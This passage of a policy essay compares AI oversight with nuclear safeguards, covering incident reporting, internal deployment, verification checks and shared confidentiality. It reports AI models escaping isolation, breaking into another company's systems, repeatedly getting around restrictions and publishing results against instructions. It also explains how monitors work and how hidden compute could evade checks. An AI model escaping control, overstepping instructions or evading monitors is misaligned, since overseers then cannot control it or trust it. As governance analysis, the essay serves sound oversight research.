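The argument about access is convincing. A hospital in a country without suitable data centres has good reason to want a model that it can run itself and that keeps patients' records on its own computers. The evidence that restriction makes use less visible is weaker. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But these were public tools, so the companies that ran them could probably see the use even though the employers could not. Likewise, if a customer strips the safety training from a closed model, the provider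 can inspect the training examples, close the account and delete the altered model, which nobody can do when the model is a copy on a private server.

Gomes accepts that the features of open weights that give poorer countries independence also let people remove safeguards. Gomes proposes putting controls in the hardware, so that chips can prove what they are running, and giving an international institution a role like the IAEA's. If this worked, outsiders could check how private hardware is being used. But secure hardware of this kind is years from widespread use, and Gomes acknowledges that older chips and civil liberties would both pose problems. Records of what people run on their chips could be used to identify dissidents as well as criminals.

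### Use before release

A model is already in service when only the developer's own staff use it. Nuclear rules are stricter about when operation begins, since a reactor operator normally needs a licence before loading fuel, even if the plant is not yet ready to sell electricity. Many American and European legal texts on AI use "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use, and some explicitly include it.

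OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. OpenAI tightened these requirements after a research model escaped from its isolated environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

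日本時事新聞 explains that during research, OpenAI trains its models without internet access and relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet rely on a model's training to prevent harm. On 20 September, a model in training got through a fault in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That system would have saved little time in September if people spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

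When OpenAI's staff begin ordinary work with a model, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, although nobody outside the company would see it happen. Before allowing this access, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Afterwards, OpenAI monitors everything its frontier models produce in internal use, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

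Release brings in far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm. OpenAI then adds outside testing for its most capable models and relies more on investigating misuse after it happens.

Watching how staff use a model can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for long periods. During limited internal use, it kept trying to get around restrictions where older models would have given up. Once, it posted results on a public website against instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already copied the method. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that evaluates whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. It then restored limited access.

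Only OpenAI could have done this monitoring, because only OpenAI had the records. The company also decides on safeguards itself, and no outsider has to agree before its staff start using a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result.

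OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, however, announced in November that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. This suggests that developers could keep monitoring use while an outside body checks how well they do it, which would be more practical than having a central body read everyone's prompts. An assessor could, for example, plant 200 dangerous requests among ordinary ones and count how many the monitors caught, without reading any customer's messages. IAEA inspectors similarly take their own samples to check an operator's measurements. The method would also work for cloud companies and large product makers, but not for private hardware, where there is no monitor to test.

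### Incident reporting

Continuous monitoring requires a stream of prompts and outputs. A body that collects incident reports only needs to know which model was involved, what happened and when, who was harmed, and what the company did about it. A developer can report this to an outsider without handing over the model or its users' conversations.

Nuclear governance has had a system of this kind for decades. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive material from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Later that year, governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Under it, if an accident could spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, a country must immediately notify the IAEA and any states that may be affected. Each party names a national authority and a contact point so that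 the warning reaches somebody who can act on it.

Under the convention, a party without nuclear activities of its own can also ask the IAEA to study how to set up radiation monitoring if it borders a country that has an active nuclear programme and has not joined. Monitoring may let the party detect radiation from an accident that its neighbour has not reported.

The IAEA has run an Incident and Emergency Centre since 2005. It passes on notifications, assesses how an emergency may develop, arranges help on request, coordinates the work of international organisations and informs the public. The IAEA says that more than 1,200 users in over 150 countries can exchange warnings through the centre's online system at any hour, whatever the cause of the emergency. It also says that when it had 171 members, about three quarters of them belonged to the underlying treaties on notification and assistance.

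The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 already impose reporting duties on AI developers.

| | Nuclear notification convention | EU AI Act | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The state responsible for the facility or activity | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models |
| Who receives the report | IAEA and states that may be affected | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
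| What counts | A release that could threaten safety in another state | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Deadline | Immediately | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

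The European and Californian offices can receive these reports without being able to test a model or watch its users. But neither law sets up anything like the IAEA's exchange between governments. Telling California about a dangerous failure would not also warn India or Brazil, where people might be using the same model. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments notify one another of dangerous AI incidents, which would fill part of this gap. Wasil proposes an AI counterpart to the IAEA's centre that would also make sure crisis channels worked and developers had emergency plans.

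Such a centre would have to define what counts as an incident. Radiation crossing a border can be measured, but AI incidents can be harder to classify. No one seems to have been hurt in July's intrusion into Hugging Face, for example. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The July model was taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, but OpenAI did not mean it to attack another company, so lawyers could disagree about whether the state was entitled to a report. Under its own broader policy, OpenAI investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it causes harm, and any employee can propose publishing a case. If staff disagree about publication, the company's own safety group decides.

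Internal use is partly covered. California requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company follows both laws. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

Open-weight models leave a bigger gap, since a developer cannot report incidents it never hears about. Gomes explains that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Removing a model's safeguards may take a few dozen training examples and a few minutes, which is well below that threshold. Reports would have to come from victims, hospitals, banks and security firms instead. California's law already gives the public a way to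 report incidents, but a victim may have no way to know that a model was involved. Scientists can trace reactor fallout to a type of source by its radioactive isotopes, but a fraudulent email written by K3.1 Pro may look much like one written by a person.

Receiving a report is also easier than checking whether it is right. After the July intrusion, OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike, while METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research published separate reports. They were reconstructing what a model had done inside a private company's systems, which requires staff, as well as logs and technical details that no incident form would contain.

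## Whether separate bodies could oversee the same private developers

The organisations that studied July's intrusion into Hugging Face all had to reconstruct the same event inside private companies' systems. If governments gave compute accounting, model evaluation and deployment monitoring to separate bodies, those bodies would likewise often have to ask the same few developers for access. Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a government has already promised to let them in.

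### Who owes the inspectors access

A safeguards agreement binds a state, not a company. Under the IAEA's standard terms, the state's obligation covers peaceful nuclear activities "carried out under its control anywhere", which would include a plant the government ran in another country.

The state must also run a national system to account for its nuclear material. IAEA inspectors must make full use of this system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. According to the IAEA, the committee that drafted the terms in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to provide the basis for international safeguards.

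That organisation deals with the companies. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018) describes an authority that licenses nuclear activities, inspects the licence holders and enforces the rules. The guide includes a model regulation for governments to adapt, with articles on records, transfers of material, inspections and confidential information. If an operator turned away an IAEA inspector, the agency would complain to the government, which could penalise the operator.

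Private ownership doesn't prevent this. A private company, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, operates Rokkasho, and private utilities run most American power reactors. One company can also do several jobs. Orano, a French company that is mostly state-owned, both enriches uranium and reprocesses used fuel, but at different plants. Each plant has its own accounts, so a transfer between them appears in both sets.

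An AI developer can train a model, test it and offer it to customers on the same chips in one data centre. Nothing has to leave the building between these stages, so there is no shipment to record. The developer may also rent chips in one country, employ researchers from a dozen others and serve users in most of the world. No treaty makes any government answerable to other governments for all these activities.

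### How Washington reached the developers

In June 2026 the US government first asked AI companies to cooperate and then, ten days later, gave one of them an order.

The White House made the request in its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specifies that these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

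It also splits the work between agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, based on a classified test of the models' cyber abilities. The Treasury leads the creation of a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber defence agency design the framework together, and the Commerce Department advises them. Oversight of American developers is therefore already partly divided by function. But these agencies all answer to one president, who can settle their disputes and tell them to share information, while separate international bodies would have nobody in that position.

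Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June to put two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

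This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the likely legal basis was a kind of letter that lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement immediately. American rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

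It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. If it was the model weights, the controls would shut out foreign researchers at the company but hardly affect ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The government could instead argue that dangerous answers from the model were controlled technology. A ban on all foreign use is harder to justify, since export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to change that. A nuclear export official may not know what a buyer will do with a machine tool, but does know that the tool is the export.

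OpenAI limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what can happen to one that displeases the government. In June, an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, had pointed out that mandatory licensing would need existing legal authority or a new law, and that the executive order cites no such authority.

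The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists as an unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States could shut out the UK's AI Security Institute or a future international evaluator. Under a nuclear safeguards agreement, by contrast, the state has to help inspectors gain access.

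American power over American companies also has limited reach. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Trump's framework leaves out open models and depends on developers' cooperation, which the government can't expect from laboratories in rival countries. The day after Anthropic withdrew its models, the Chinese company Z.ai released one that anyone could download. Z.ai advertised the model as available across borders, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its own as free of export-control risk, according to an article in Lawfare.

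### Facility, firm or jurisdiction

Governments could organise oversight around data centres, companies or countries. Each choice suits some functions better than others.

| Unit of oversight | What overseers can learn or control | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Facility (a data centre) | Which chips are there, how long they run and who rents them | What the resulting models can do; work spread over many sites |
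| Firm (a developer) | Training plans, models, safeguards, internal use and incidents | Copies outside the firm; developers outside the scheme |
| Jurisdiction (a state) | Licences, exports and penalties | Developers and downloads beyond the reach of its courts |

Compute accounting suits oversight at the facility level, and parts of it need very little confidential information. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work it is doing.

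The firm is a suitable target for evaluation and much of deployment monitoring because it has the models and the records and can change how a model behaves. Belfield thinks international governance could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. An overseer could manage that many relationships, but with so few companies, losing the cooperation of one could leave it unable to monitor a large part of the frontier.

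Neither kind of oversight has much force unless a state backs it. Belfield proposes that each government oversee both training on its territory and training by companies based there. If an American company trained a model in Norway, the American and Norwegian governments would both have a claim to oversee the training. When uranium crosses a border, the exporting and importing states agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other. The training run would have no such point, because both claims would last until it ended.

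A state may also be lenient with its own developers. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes national standards as promising for deployment but less likely to work for development if countries are racing one another. It also notes that the IAEA's methods apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted such intrusive inspection. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which as recognised nuclear-weapon states have no obligation to accept full safeguards. So the arrangement in which a state answers for its companies has been tested least in the countries that matter most for AI. Certifying each country's regulator, as Trager and colleagues proposed, would not avoid this problem, because the United States and China would still have to agree to the audits.

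### Four checks and how they depend on one another

Baker and colleagues started from a framework the IAEA uses and worked out what inspectors would need to verify about large-scale AI. They split correctness and completeness into two checks each. A developer that passes all four cannot have broken the rules on a large scale.

| Check | What inspectors verify | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
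| Accurate declarations (1.A) | The developer trained and ran its models as it claimed | The developer's declaration |
| Evaluations (1.B) | The declared models, data and code have the required properties | Confirmation that the declaration is accurate |
| Known data centres (2.A) | Declared work accounts for how the chips were used | A list of data centres and an accurate account of the work |
| Hidden data centres (2.B) | Nobody has a large undeclared site or collection of chips | The same list, to tell known sites from unknown ones |

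Baker and colleagues state explicitly that an evaluation depends on an accurate declaration. Without one, an evaluator could test a model perfectly and still be testing the wrong model. The accounts for known data centres also depend on accurate declarations, because inspectors subtract the computing used for declared work from the total to see what is left. If a developer exaggerates how much computing its declared work took, it can use the excess to hide an undeclared job.

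The search for hidden data centres is the easiest check to give to a separate body, because it requires a list of chips and sites but no model weights or training code. The other three checks all concern what a developer did with its chips and models, so they are harder to divide among separate bodies.

Inspectors can still work on all four at once. An evaluator can start before the accountants finish, as long as everyone treats the result as provisional until the accountants confirm that the evaluator tested the right model.

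A sensible developer that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose three of the four checks each have a 95% chance of catching a violation, and the fourth, the search for hidden sites, has a 40% chance. A developer that builds a hidden site faces a 40% chance of being caught, however good the other three checks are. If four bodies ran the checks on separate budgets, a government could spend heavily on a better evaluator and gain almost nothing. Somebody would have to compare the checks and move money to the weakest.

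Small violations can also add up. Suppose the limit for an unapproved training run is 10^26 operations, and a developer does 6 × 10^25 in unrecorded hours at a known data centre and another 6 × 10^25 at a hidden one. Each body would find an amount below the limit, although the total is above it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the limit for each check. Both bodies would then raise the alarm, but they would need more precise measurements and would investigate more harmless activity. Alternatively, the two bodies could share their totals.

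Nuclear governance never separated the job of verifying that a state's declarations are correct from that of verifying that they are complete. The IAEA (2013) describes doing both as its right and obligation. It learned the danger of concentrating on correctness from Iraq, where a secret weapons programme went undetected while safeguards, according to the IAEA, focused mainly on what states had declared.

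The four checks do not match the three AI functions exactly. A compute accounting body would handle most of the checking of declarations and data centres, and an evaluation body would run the tests. Baker and colleagues treat deployment as another use of chips, so a monitoring body would take part in both checks on declared work. The checks also cover only activity that occupies thousands of chips for months, so they miss some very consequential changes to models.

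### One model and three bodies

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. The run takes about 58 days on 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The accounting body confirms that the chip-hours match the declaration. The evaluation body then tests the finished model, version A, and finds that it solves few of the hardest hacking tasks.

Before release, the developer trains the model a little more to make it better at fixing software. This takes 10^22 operations, one twenty-thousandth of the original amount, which the data centre could do in about four minutes. The result, version B, is also much better at breaking into networks. The developer does not notice this and releases version B under the name that version A had during testing.

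| Stage | Accounting body | Evaluation body | Monitoring body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Chip-hours that match the declaration | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Testing | A small, declared use of chips | Version A and its scores | Nothing |
| Extra training | Four minutes of chip time, well within the margin of error | Nothing, unless the developer reports it | Nothing |
| Service | Heavy chip use, declared as answering customers | Nothing, unless someone asks for a new test | Version B's use and any reported harm |

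A month later a criminal uses the model to break into a company, and the monitoring body hears about it. Its staff look up the evaluation and see that the model did poorly at hacking. They might conclude that the criminal was unusually skilled, or that the evaluators were careless. Although each of the three bodies did its job and nobody lied, none has a record of the real explanation, which is that the developer changed the model after the test.

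Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* warns about the same gap in compute thresholds, and recommends combining the thresholds with evaluations, incident reports and a way to detect important changes after training. In the imagined case, three bodies do most of this work, but nobody is responsible for connecting it.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A test result for "the model" would mean little unless the evaluators specified which product they had tested.

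Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and a report of this led to the export controls. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anyone who monitored the service by reading its answers would need to know which model wrote each one.

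### What a uranium cylinder brings with it

Nuclear inspectors connect records from different places by measuring the material again. Uranium hexafluoride travels from an enrichment plant to a fuel plant in a steel cylinder, and the paperwork can include the weight, the uranium's measured enrichment and the number on the cylinder's seal.

Suppose a cylinder holds 2,000 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 4%. Uranium makes up about 68% of that weight, or roughly 1,350 kg, including 54 kg of uranium-235. The fuel plant weighs the cylinder, measures the enrichment and checks the seal. An intact seal with the right number is evidence that nobody opened the cylinder on the way. The weight and enrichment show whether the right amount of the right material arrived. If the fuel plant measured 3.5% instead of 4%, the accounts would be short by nearly 7 kg of uranium-235.

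The IAEA's standard agreement requires states to have procedures for investigating differences between the shipper's measurements and the receiver's. Inspectors also check the flow of material and the operator's measuring system, according to the IAEA. Two companies, their governments and the IAEA can all compare the same few numbers without anyone having to reveal how the enrichment plant works.

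The nearest thing an AI model has to a seal number is a code that an evaluator can calculate from its weights file. If the evaluation body recorded the code for version A and the monitoring body had the code for version B, they would see at once that the codes did not match.

But a model has no useful equivalent of weight or assay. Version B's file may be the same size as version A's, and evaluators would need to run another evaluation to find out what the extra training did. The code changes completely even if the developer alters a single number, so a mismatch does not show whether the change is trivial or dangerous. A copy compressed to save money would also fail to match. If every mismatch led to a full evaluation, the evaluators would spend much of their time on harmless changes.

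Besides the code for the weights, a useful record would therefore need to include the version the model came from, the safeguards, instructions and tools in use, and the evaluation that covered this combination. The developer would have to file a new record after each change, and the evaluation body would decide which changes needed a new test.

Someone would also have to check that the developer was really using the version it had recorded. A customer who uses a model over the internet cannot inspect its weights, whereas anyone who receives a cylinder can weigh it. Inspectors could rerun a sample of past requests on the recorded model and see whether the answers matched. Baker and colleagues include this among the checks on declared work. The check requires developers to keep customers' requests and answers for long enough, which has drawbacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping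 customer data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and acknowledged that the policy carried "real costs" with customers.

### Trade secrets and concentrated power

The IAEA may not pass on what it learns through safeguards to any state, organisation or person, with narrow exceptions for its board and for staff who need the information. This rule does little harm to nuclear governance because the CTBTO and export officials do not need inspectors' files. If AI governance were divided among separate bodies, the same rule would severely weaken it, because an accounting body that discovered extra training could not tell the evaluators.

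AI bodies would need an agreed list of the information they could share. For routine work, the list could be limited to codes for model versions, dates, and whether each check passed. After an incident they would need more, because evaluators trying to find out why version B was better at hacking might have to examine the training data and code, which competitors would want.

Each body with access is another place from which secrets can leak. If three bodies each had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. But splitting the work could limit what a thief gets from breaking into one body, perhaps to a list of chips, whereas a single agency could hold everything. This works only if each body keeps to its own part. If all three hold copies of the weights, the secrets are less safe than they would be with a single agency.

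Some information also loses its value once an inspector has it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting a country's explosives doesn't reduce its stock, whereas "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". A rival who learns which software flaws a government plans to exploit can repair them. Evaluators who test models on real software may collect such flaws, so a leak from an evaluation body could be dangerous even if it contained nothing about how the model was made.

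Although secrecy is the best argument for a single overseer, the events of June give good reason not to have one. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, and its testing centre later assessed the repaired safeguards. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the danger and that the government's initial evidence was only verbal. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that less capable public models could find the same software flaws. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless" and wanted Congress to create a defined process.

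The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly use such power to give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or to delay one company's release to help a competitor. The Center wants Congress to require disclosure and to let companies challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

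A separate evaluator would help here even if it shared everything with the accountants, because the official who ordered a withdrawal would have to rely on someone else's findings. For the same reason, the IAEA is separate from the governments that impose sanctions. This division between establishing facts and acting on them does not depend on a material chain. As a similar precaution, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve the use of monitoring hardware that can also switch chips off.

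Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a more drastic way to limit inspection, an international monopoly on the most advanced AI. With only one authorised developer, monitoring could be less intrusive, although countries might lose some sovereignty. A monopoly would also give one organisation a great deal of power, which would increase the need for a separate body to oversee it.

Some chips have a feature called confidential computing, which may allow several bodies to use the same secrets without each holding a copy. The parties supply encrypted information to a program they have all examined, and the chip releases only the agreed result. An evaluator could test a model without showing the developer its questions or seeing the model's weights. Baker and colleagues think the same equipment could run tests for many different rules, so an accounting body and an evaluation body could share it.

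The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a flaw in shared equipment would affect every body that relied on it. The method works best for tests with a fixed question and a short answer. Human evaluators learn more by changing their questions as they go, but what they learn is harder to confine. In METR's study of Anthropic's research, much of the most informative evidence had several plausible interpretations. If two bodies disagreed about such evidence, a machine that reported only "pass" or "fail" could not resolve the disagreement, and staff from both would have to see the evidence themselves.
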